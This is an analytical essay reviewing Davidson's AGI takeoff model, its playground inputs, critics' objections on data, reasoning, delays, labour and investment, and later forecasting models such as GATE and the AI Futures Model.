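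The website also states the AGI requirement in FLOP "using 2022 algorithms", while Davidson's report uses 2020 algorithms. Algorithms improved between those years, so 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms is a slightly higher requirement. At the rate of progress Davidson assumed, this would delay AGI by about half a year, so it can't explain why the playground's date is earlier.

The Monte Carlo figures are harder to reconcile, because both pairs appear on the same website without an explanation. Most likely, the two pages report runs with different inputs and one page was never updated. A difference in definitions does not seem to explain the discrepancy. *Monte Carlo analysis* lists separate median dates for AGI (2043.2) and full automation (2043.3), and none of its other measures of takeoff has a median of 3.6 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* restricts its takeoff figure to runs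 that reach AGI before 2100, but the same restriction applies to the 2.9-year figure. 2043 and 2.9 years are the better figures to cite, since the full table of results supports them and Davidson's summary repeats them.

Even that table is easy to misread. The median date for 20% automation is 2038.3 and the median for full automation is 2043.3, which suggests a five-year takeoff, yet the median takeoff is 2.9 years. Subtracting the medians fails because the run with the median starting date is usually not the run with the median finishing date. Subtraction does work for averages. The average dates are 2046.5 and 2051.5, and the average takeoff is 5.1 years, pulled up by a minority of very slow runs. So "about three years" (the median) and "about five years" (the average) can both be correct summaries of the same 10,000 runs. Davidson's separate best-guess run also has a five-year takeoff,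 which makes it easy to confuse with the average.

The summary also has a smaller inconsistency, giving the 90th percentile of takeoff as about 11 years in the text and 12.5 in the table. Davidson's personal probabilities are consistent between January and June, so these discrepancies reflect different runs and loose editing more than changes in his views.

### What the tool did for the debate

Before 2023, someone who found a takeoff forecast implausible mostly had to answer it with another argument. With the playground, Kokotajlo could identify three numbers he disagreed with Davidson about and show how changing them affected the forecast. The critic who wanted a harsher parallelisation penalty could do the same, and the two could then test that change in each other's scenarios to see where they disagreed and how much it mattered.

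Davidson's guesses also strongly influenced the results of users who disagreed with him. Alexander counted 66 inputs, so Kokotajlo's run, which changed three, still used 63 of Davidson's values. Davidson sensibly advised users with no opinion about an input to leave it alone, but hardly anyone has opinions about fifty secondary inputs. Two users who each change a few inputs and get a rapid takeoff have therefore not confirmed it independently.

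Assumptions that have no input field in the playground are even harder to notice. One is the rule that spreads training requirements over the easier tasks. The critic who objected to it found the problem in the code. Publishing the code made that possible, but few users will read it, particularly when its front page tells them not to. The reviewer thought the model's choices of equation could be "completely off", and compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer still thought it was worth doing, because it gives people a baseline to criticise and compare with what happens.

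The user who updated the inputs found the playground's interface too coarse for precise measurements and year-by-year adjustments, so they worked out the detailed scenarios in spreadsheets. The spreadsheets allowed growth in compute to slow as costs rose, but left out the feedback from AI to research, the main thing Davidson had added to Bio Anchors. The user restored some of that feedback by hand for the final year before full automation. The update's conservative date of 2035 and aggressive date of 2026 come from these spreadsheets, so they are not outputs of the Full Takeoff Model in the same sense as 2040 or 2044.

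Kokotajlo predicted in 2023 that later researchers would criticise the model and build on it instead of starting again. A reader later reviewed Davidson's essay on the forum, probably around the end of 2024, when it became eligible for the site's annual review. The reviewer called the model "still (unfortunately)" the world's best model of AGI takeoff and urged people to play with it.

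## What the model leaves out, and how later models responded

The playground has 66 inputs, but none for the supply of training data, the time hospitals take to adopt new software or the risk of a war over Taiwan. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, Davidson lists the main things he left out and says which way each would move the forecast. Most would slow takeoff, but a sudden leap in AI's abilities would speed it up. The critic who wanted a harsher parallelisation penalty added several more, all of which would delay AGI.

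### Data and training environments

The simulation treats effective compute as the only ingredient of a training run. But under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who multiplies a run's physical compute by 10,000 also needs about 100 times as much data. Davidson says that takeoff would be slower if good data takes a long time to accumulate, and faster if developers can get it quickly. He suggests that a fuller model might have a combined gap, which developers could cross with more compute or better data.

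The critic expected training data to get worse. AI-written text was spreading across the web, and researchers had found that models trained on such text gradually lose the rarer parts of what people write. Hiring people to produce fresh data might not help, because in one study between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site used language models to do the job. Authors were suing developers over copyright, newspapers were withdrawing their articles, and doctors' associations might do the same with medical data. The critic thought all this could delay automation by years and leave some sectors almost untouched.

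In an exchange with Davidson, the critic agreed that better synthetic data (training data generated by AI) would ease the problem. The data would have to be accurate in its details and match the real world's mix of common and rare cases.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026, assuming no major gains in how efficiently models use data. As of late 2026, AI is still improving quickly. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the AI completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

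But progress has been uneven in a way that suggests training environments matter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software engineering tasks than on METR's test tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. Developers can train AI on such tasks without limit because a computer can score every attempt. Easy checking also helps an agent while it works, because it can keep trying until its program passes. The factor of 20 therefore does not measure the effect of training alone.

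If ease of checking is a large part of the explanation, leaving out environments biases the forecast in both directions. AI gets good at coding earlier than its training compute would suggest, which speeds up AI research. It takes longer to get good at work that is hard to score, which widens the gap between partial and full automation. Playground users can imitate this by making research easier to automate and widening the gap, but they have to guess both numbers.

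### Would the algorithms of 2020 have been enough?

Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. The same critic denied this, arguing that language models learn which words tend to occur together but cannot infer abstract rules and apply them to new situations. On this view, no amount of compute would let them replace people in most jobs. The critic expected researchers to solve the problem eventually, but thought progress might stop until they did.

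Much of the evidence came from tests on which people did far better than machines. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of visual puzzles, each with its own rule to work out from a few examples. In late 2023, the best program solved 31% of the hidden puzzles, while people averaged 84%. In another experiment, models could predict what Python code would print but failed when told that lists were numbered from one instead of zero.

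ARC's developers have since released harder versions, and AI has caught up on those too. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that version in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026, but Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

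These results refute the claim that systems descended from the language models of 2023 cannot handle unfamiliar rules. They don't prove Davidson's premise, because developers both added compute and changed their methods, most obviously by training models to reason step by step. The critic had told a commenter that AI was "a major breakthrough or two away" from abstract reasoning, and reasoning models could count as one.

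It is hard to say what would refute the premise, because Davidson allows the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with their enormous computers before the final training run. They might have discovered step-by-step reasoning in that time, in which case it would count as something 2020's ideas could achieve. The premise is a convenient way to measure progress, but a poor one if some future advance does something that no amount of extra compute could have done.

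The critic also made a narrower point about reliability, which puzzle scores do not refute. Banks and hospitals will not hand over a job to AI if one failure in a thousand could ruin them, and a time horizon measured at a 50% success rate is no evidence of such reliability. Very high reliability might be among the last things AI achieves, which is another reason to expect a wide gap.

### Sudden advances

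If AGI does need new ideas, takeoff could also be faster than the model predicts. A commenter on the critic's essay thought existing models would soon be good enough to help researchers search for better designs, and expected they would find one that needed far less data and compute. That would be an abrupt break with earlier trends.

The reviewer of Davidson's draft had a similar worry about advances like step-by-step reasoning, which *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares to a person switching from quick intuition to deliberate thought.

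The simulation can represent a fast transition only with a narrow gap. Davidson found the specific arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing, but still gave a 6% chance to a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. At the best-guess run's pace before takeoff, ten years of progress is 4.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so one such jump could cover the whole 4-OOM gap.

Reasoning models have not caused a jump of that size. METR's time horizon doubled almost five times between March 2025 and November 2026, which is very fast, but the increase took 20 months and many new models. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose more abruptly, though a single test can go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved while AI's general ability improves at a steady rate. The evidence so far fits Davidson's expectation of steep but continuous progress, but it cannot rule out a later jump.

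### Delays between invention and use

In the simulation, firms put AI to work as soon as it can do a task. Adding delays would postpone AI's help with research and so slow the growth of its abilities. Davidson expects this effect to be small because AI developers and chipmakers can use AI internally without waiting for customers or regulators.

Delays can nonetheless make AI's impact on the world more sudden, if firms take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* mentions this possibility, and made-up dates show how it could work:

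| Share of tasks | AI is able to do them | Delay | AI actually does them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2030 | 4 years | 2034 |
| 100% | 2034 | 1 year | 2035 |

AI takes four years to go from being able to do 20% of the work to being able to do all of it, but its impact, meaning the share of the work it actually does, goes from 20% to 100% in only one year. AI can already do all of the work by the time it is doing 20% of it. Whether delays make takeoff slower or faster therefore depends on whether one measures abilities, impact or a mixture of the two.

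Davidson allows for delays partly by using a smaller effective FLOP gap, but the reviewer thought this could not substitute for a fixed delay.

Suppose that software improves at a rate equal to its own level, starting at 1, or 100% a year:

growth rate of software = level of the software in use

If researchers use every improvement immediately, the software's growth rate rises as it gets better, and its level becomes infinite after exactly one year. If each improvement takes three months to come into use, growth over any three-month period depends only on software that existed when the period began. That software has a finite level and can produce only a finite improvement, so the level never becomes infinite. With the delay, software in this example is about 4 times better after a year and about 40 times better after 18 months.

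Growth can be infinite only if the delay shrinks towards zero as improvements speed up. A smaller gap leaves runaway growth in place and only reduces how far AI has to improve. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that delays will shrink to zero or to include them in the model.

The reviewer is right about the mathematics. Infinite growth was never possible because real software has limits, but a delay still matters if it is long compared with the time software takes to double. In the median forecast, software doubles about every ten weeks one year before full automation. A delay of a few days would hardly affect this, but a delay of three months would be longer than the doubling time. AI developers may be able to keep the delay to a few days for a new coding tool, but probably not for improvements that require a new training run.

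### Displaced workers and new kinds of work

The simulation also moves people to the remaining tasks instantly. Davidson told a reader that this is reasonable for AI that does part of a job, such as suggesting code to a programmer, but wrong for AI that replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving. He expected the error to matter little for takeoff because few jobs in AI research would disappear all at once.

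The critic who argued for longer timelines thought the error would noticeably reduce economic growth. One study found that telephone operators whose jobs were automated in the twentieth century were ten times as likely as other operators to be in lower-paid work a decade later. Another found that industrial robots reduce local employment.

Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), allows for this by letting users choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or never work again. Under Davidson's formula, if AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantities and ρ is −0.5, output rises 8-fold when workers move and 4-fold when they don't.

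The critic also disputed the assumption that AI must match people's output before it replaces them. Suppose a bank pays a trader $100,000 a year to bring in $150,000. A program that brings in $140,000 and costs almost nothing is worse at trading but far more profitable, so the bank will switch, and output will fall by $10,000. The critic concluded that automating half of all tasks might raise GDP 1.5-fold instead of doubling it, which would leave less money for chips and research.

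This is a good argument about a single trader, but a program that costs almost nothing is also easy to copy, and in the simulation most of the gain comes from the number of copies. The critic later accepted that AI investment could grow even if GDP did not, because investors could spend a larger share of GDP on AI. Since AI's effect on GDP is the weaker of the model's two feedback loops before AGI, this objection would probably change the growth figures much more than the date of full automation.

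New kinds of work are harder to include because the model's list of tasks is fixed at 2020. If people keep inventing tasks that AI can't do, AI could master everything on the list without replacing all human labour. If new tasks made up a fifth of all work by then, AI would do the other 80%, and output would rise between 5-fold and 125-fold by Davidson's formula. Despite that increase, human work would still limit growth.

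Davidson suggested two adjustments for people who expect important new tasks to emerge. They can lower ρ, so that tasks already automated matter less, and they can choose an AGI requirement high enough to cover the new tasks. The critic who had rewritten the schedule of training requirements replied that the second adjustment is nearly circular, because which tasks exist when AGI arrives depends on how long it takes and how the economy changes on the way. Users would have to forecast those things to choose the input, but they are what the model is meant to forecast. This critic thought that anyone who expects important new tasks should not use the model.

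That is slightly overstated, because a user could try several requirements and see whether the difference matters. But the model doesn't help the user choose among them.

The reviewer pointed out that AI will also do new kinds of thinking that people cannot do. This work could add to output, and perhaps to research, well before AI masters every human task, so it would make takeoff faster. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes such new tasks, whether in production or in research.

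### A war over Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The critic who argued for longer timelines estimated that if China invaded Taiwan and TSMC's factories stopped working, its rivals would need about 20 months to match the technology it already had. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion at 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. If an invasion would cause a 20-month delay, a 40% chance of one implies an average delay of eight months.

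Scholars of international relations had seemed more worried. In an April 2023 survey, they estimated on average a 24% chance of a Chinese attack within a year, but none occurred.

Twenty months may be too short, because anyone who matched TSMC's technology would still have to replace its output, and a new factory takes two to five years to build. But existing chips would keep running, and researchers would keep improving software. In the earlier example, the world has 2 units of computing power and makes 1 more each year. If production fell by 90%, the world would have 2.1 units after a year instead of 3. That loss is serious, but smaller than the software improvement developers have recently achieved in a single year.

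A war before takeoff would delay both the start and the end of takeoff, but might hardly change its length. A war that came after AI could already do 20% of tasks would make takeoff longer. A commenter thought the risk to the forecast would shrink after about five years as the United States built comparable factories.

### Investment as a choice

In Davidson's simulation, spending on AI speeds up when AI can do 6% of tasks and then grows at fixed rates, whether or not anyone makes a profit. He told a reader that not modelling firms' incentives was a significant weakness. For example, firms might never raise the money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, even after many investors have recognised AI's potential, because they can't capture enough of the value they create. At the growth rate measured up to early 2025, the most expensive run would reach that price around the end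 of 2027, so it is too early to tell whether firms will hit this limit.

He added that Epoch was working on a model in which investors aim for future profits. GATE comes close to this, with a planner who controls the whole economy and tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, counting future consumption for less. The planner decides how much of each year's output people consume and how much goes into chips, research on hardware and software, and other equipment. The planner spends an extra dollar on chips only if the consumption it makes possible later is worth more than what people give up now.

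Without adjustment costs, such a planner might build a century's worth of chip factories in a year. GATE includes these costs, which make it cheaper to build ten factories over ten years than all at once. A planner who knows AI will be valuable therefore starts investing early, and there is no wake-up moment. This fits what happened better than the 6% rule does, since spending on training runs surged while AI could still do very little of the world's work.

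The planner in the basic version of GATE knows what the next generation of AI will be able to do, which real investors don't. In an optional setting, the planner is unsure how much compute is needed for automation and revises its beliefs as results come in. This uncertainty makes it invest more cautiously. Another setting has the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, as a private company would.

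GATE keeps much of the 2023 model. Training runs still determine which tasks AI can do, research still gets harder as technology improves, and scarce human work still limits what plentiful AI work can achieve. Like the 2023 model, GATE leaves out data. It also still represents all progress in algorithms with one number, so it cannot capture improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. Unlike the 2023 model, it leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI.

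The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, disagreed with its description of AI workers as something an economy accumulates. He argued that an economy accumulates algorithms and specialised equipment instead. Golub also considered the fixed value of ρ a significant limitation. AI that now handles routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, so how well AI and human work substitute for each other should change during takeoff. The same objection applies to Davidson's model. Golub praised GATE for accounting for the fact that better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new ones. He knew of no earlier model that did this, but Davidson's simulation already had.

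Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more critical. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he credited GATE with a better account of how income from AI pays for chip factories, but said that it makes "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions. He could not see how the model allowed for AI that becomes a better researcher as training runs grow, or that speeds up factory construction. He thought this amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or more intelligent than people. The scenario he considered most likely was much more aggressive than even the one GATE's website labelled its 95th percentile. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some of the paper, and acknowledged that he might have missed something.

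Greenblatt's point about factories exposes a weakness in GATE's adjustment costs, which make the model more realistic at the start. These costs reflect how hard it is for people to expand an industry quickly. If superhuman AI could plan and run the construction, they should fall, perhaps a great deal. A model that holds them at today's level may describe the years before AGI well but predict far too slow an expansion afterwards. Davidson's model handles this later stage somewhat better because it counts each AGI as 60 human researchers, but it too lets factories expand only as fast as its spending rules allow.

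### Measured ability in place of brain comparisons

The biggest source of uncertainty in Davidson's forecast is the AGI training requirement, which he based on comparisons with the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts instead from what AI can already do. Its two main milestones are an Automated Coder, which can do all the coding in AI research, and superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose inputs made the 2023 model predict a much earlier AGI, helped build the 2025 model.

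The model still uses effective compute, but it derives the requirement for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. It first estimates how effective compute would grow without help from AI, and uses that estimate to convert the trend in time horizons by date into a trend by effective compute. It then extends the trend to the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and takes the effective compute at that point as the level at which AI can do 100% of coding. An estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers sets the lower part of the automation schedule, so the model doesn't depend on a guessed FLOP gap. A CES function then combines human and AI coding, much as in Davidson's simulation.

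This ties the forecast to measurements but requires a long extrapolation. The model's builders have used a required horizon of about 130 years of work, which at 2,000 working hours a year is about 13 doublings beyond the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026. METR found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how much the forecast depends on whether that pace changes.

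| Each doubling takes | Time for 13 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.2 years |
| the same time | 3.9 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.4 years |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for this sensitivity. Changing only the parameter that controls whether doublings get faster can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The choice of test tasks also matters. Redwood Research found horizons 20 times longer on easily checked tasks. If those were the right tasks for measuring coding ability, AI would already be more than four doublings further along.

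After the Automated Coder, progress depends more on research taste, meaning the ability to choose experiments worth running. Better taste gets more progress out of the same computers, so AI could speed up research even if experiments were a bottleneck. In simplified form, with a fixed stock of chips:

growth rate of software ∝ S^m × S^(−β)

S is the level of software. Each doubling of effective compute doubles the value of AI's research taste m times, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If m is larger than β, progress accelerates through better taste alone. This happens in 38% of runs that use the inputs of Eli Lifland, another of the model's builders. The median run takes five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Because of considerations outside the model, Lifland expects this to take about two years and Kokotajlo about one and a half.

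The group's earlier models, built for a scenario called AI 2027, had predicted full automation of coding three to five years sooner. A large part of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In Davidson's forecast, help from partial automation cuts takeoff from about 12 years to five, so takeoff would be longer if that help is weaker than he assumed.

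### Can anyone test the structure?

The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 and checking its early predictions, and also weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020. Translation, for instance, accounted for a larger share of earnings before computers made it cheap. If changing the weights changed the forecast a lot, the forecast would depend on an arbitrary choice of year.

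Checking a few early predictions is a weak test of the model, because users can fix most failures by changing an input. With the best-guess settings, the model predicted that AI would automate nothing by 2024, which was almost certainly wrong, but lowering the AGI requirement or widening the gap fixes this without changing any equation. A test of the equations would have to check how the parts of the model affect each other. For example, in the model, AI that can do half of all research tasks makes research between 2 and 8 times as productive. If developers could measure both quantities and found a speedup of only 1.3 times at that level of automation, no value of ρ would make the formula fit.

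The critic who had rewritten the schedule also objected more generally that a model's results are evidence about the world only if there are reasons to think its parts interact as the real ones do, and found few such reasons in Davidson's report. As a comic example, the critic imagined someone who predicts how many meals people will eat by multiplying the number of children they have by a random number. This forecaster could explain that the estimate will be too low if people are hungrier next week, but the correction would be pointless because the original estimate means nothing.

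This challenges how Davidson discusses his omissions. Saying that delays make the forecast too fast is useful only if the forecast is roughly right to begin with. The critic wanted him to state the conditions under which the model should be reliable, as one can for the standard models of game theory, and worried that people would otherwise use the headline figures as a starting point for policy.

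Davidson had given a partial answer for one component, the semi-endogenous growth model, after a reader doubted that such models have enough evidence behind them to be worth using. He replied that if research spending keeps growing at its past rate, the model gives the same forecast as extending the trend in technology. The two differ only if spending grows faster than that, in which case extending the trend would probably predict progress that is too slow. This is a good reason to trust the equation for moderate changes in research effort, but a much weaker one when AI multiplies research effort a hundredfold, because no field has ever experienced that.

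No comparable history supports the rule that links training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The meal example is still unfair to the model as a whole, because more compute and more research have led to more capable AI, whereas the random number has nothing to do with meals.

A simpler model makes such assumptions easier to examine. METR's alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR argues that detailed models can be more accurate but are also harder to understand and more likely to fit noise in the data. However, a model with eight parameters has to leave out even more than Davidson's does.

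The best defence of the 2023 model is that its mistakes are easy to locate. Golub wrote of GATE that explicit formulas give people "a starting point to argue about", and Davidson's have done so. Critics could point to the missing delays, the 6% trigger and the brain-based requirement, and later researchers replaced the trigger and the requirement. An informal argument that takeoff will take "a few years" has no parts to replace. However, GATE and the AI Futures Model both kept effective compute and the CES treatment of automation, so agreement with Davidson's model would not be independent evidence that those two parts are right.
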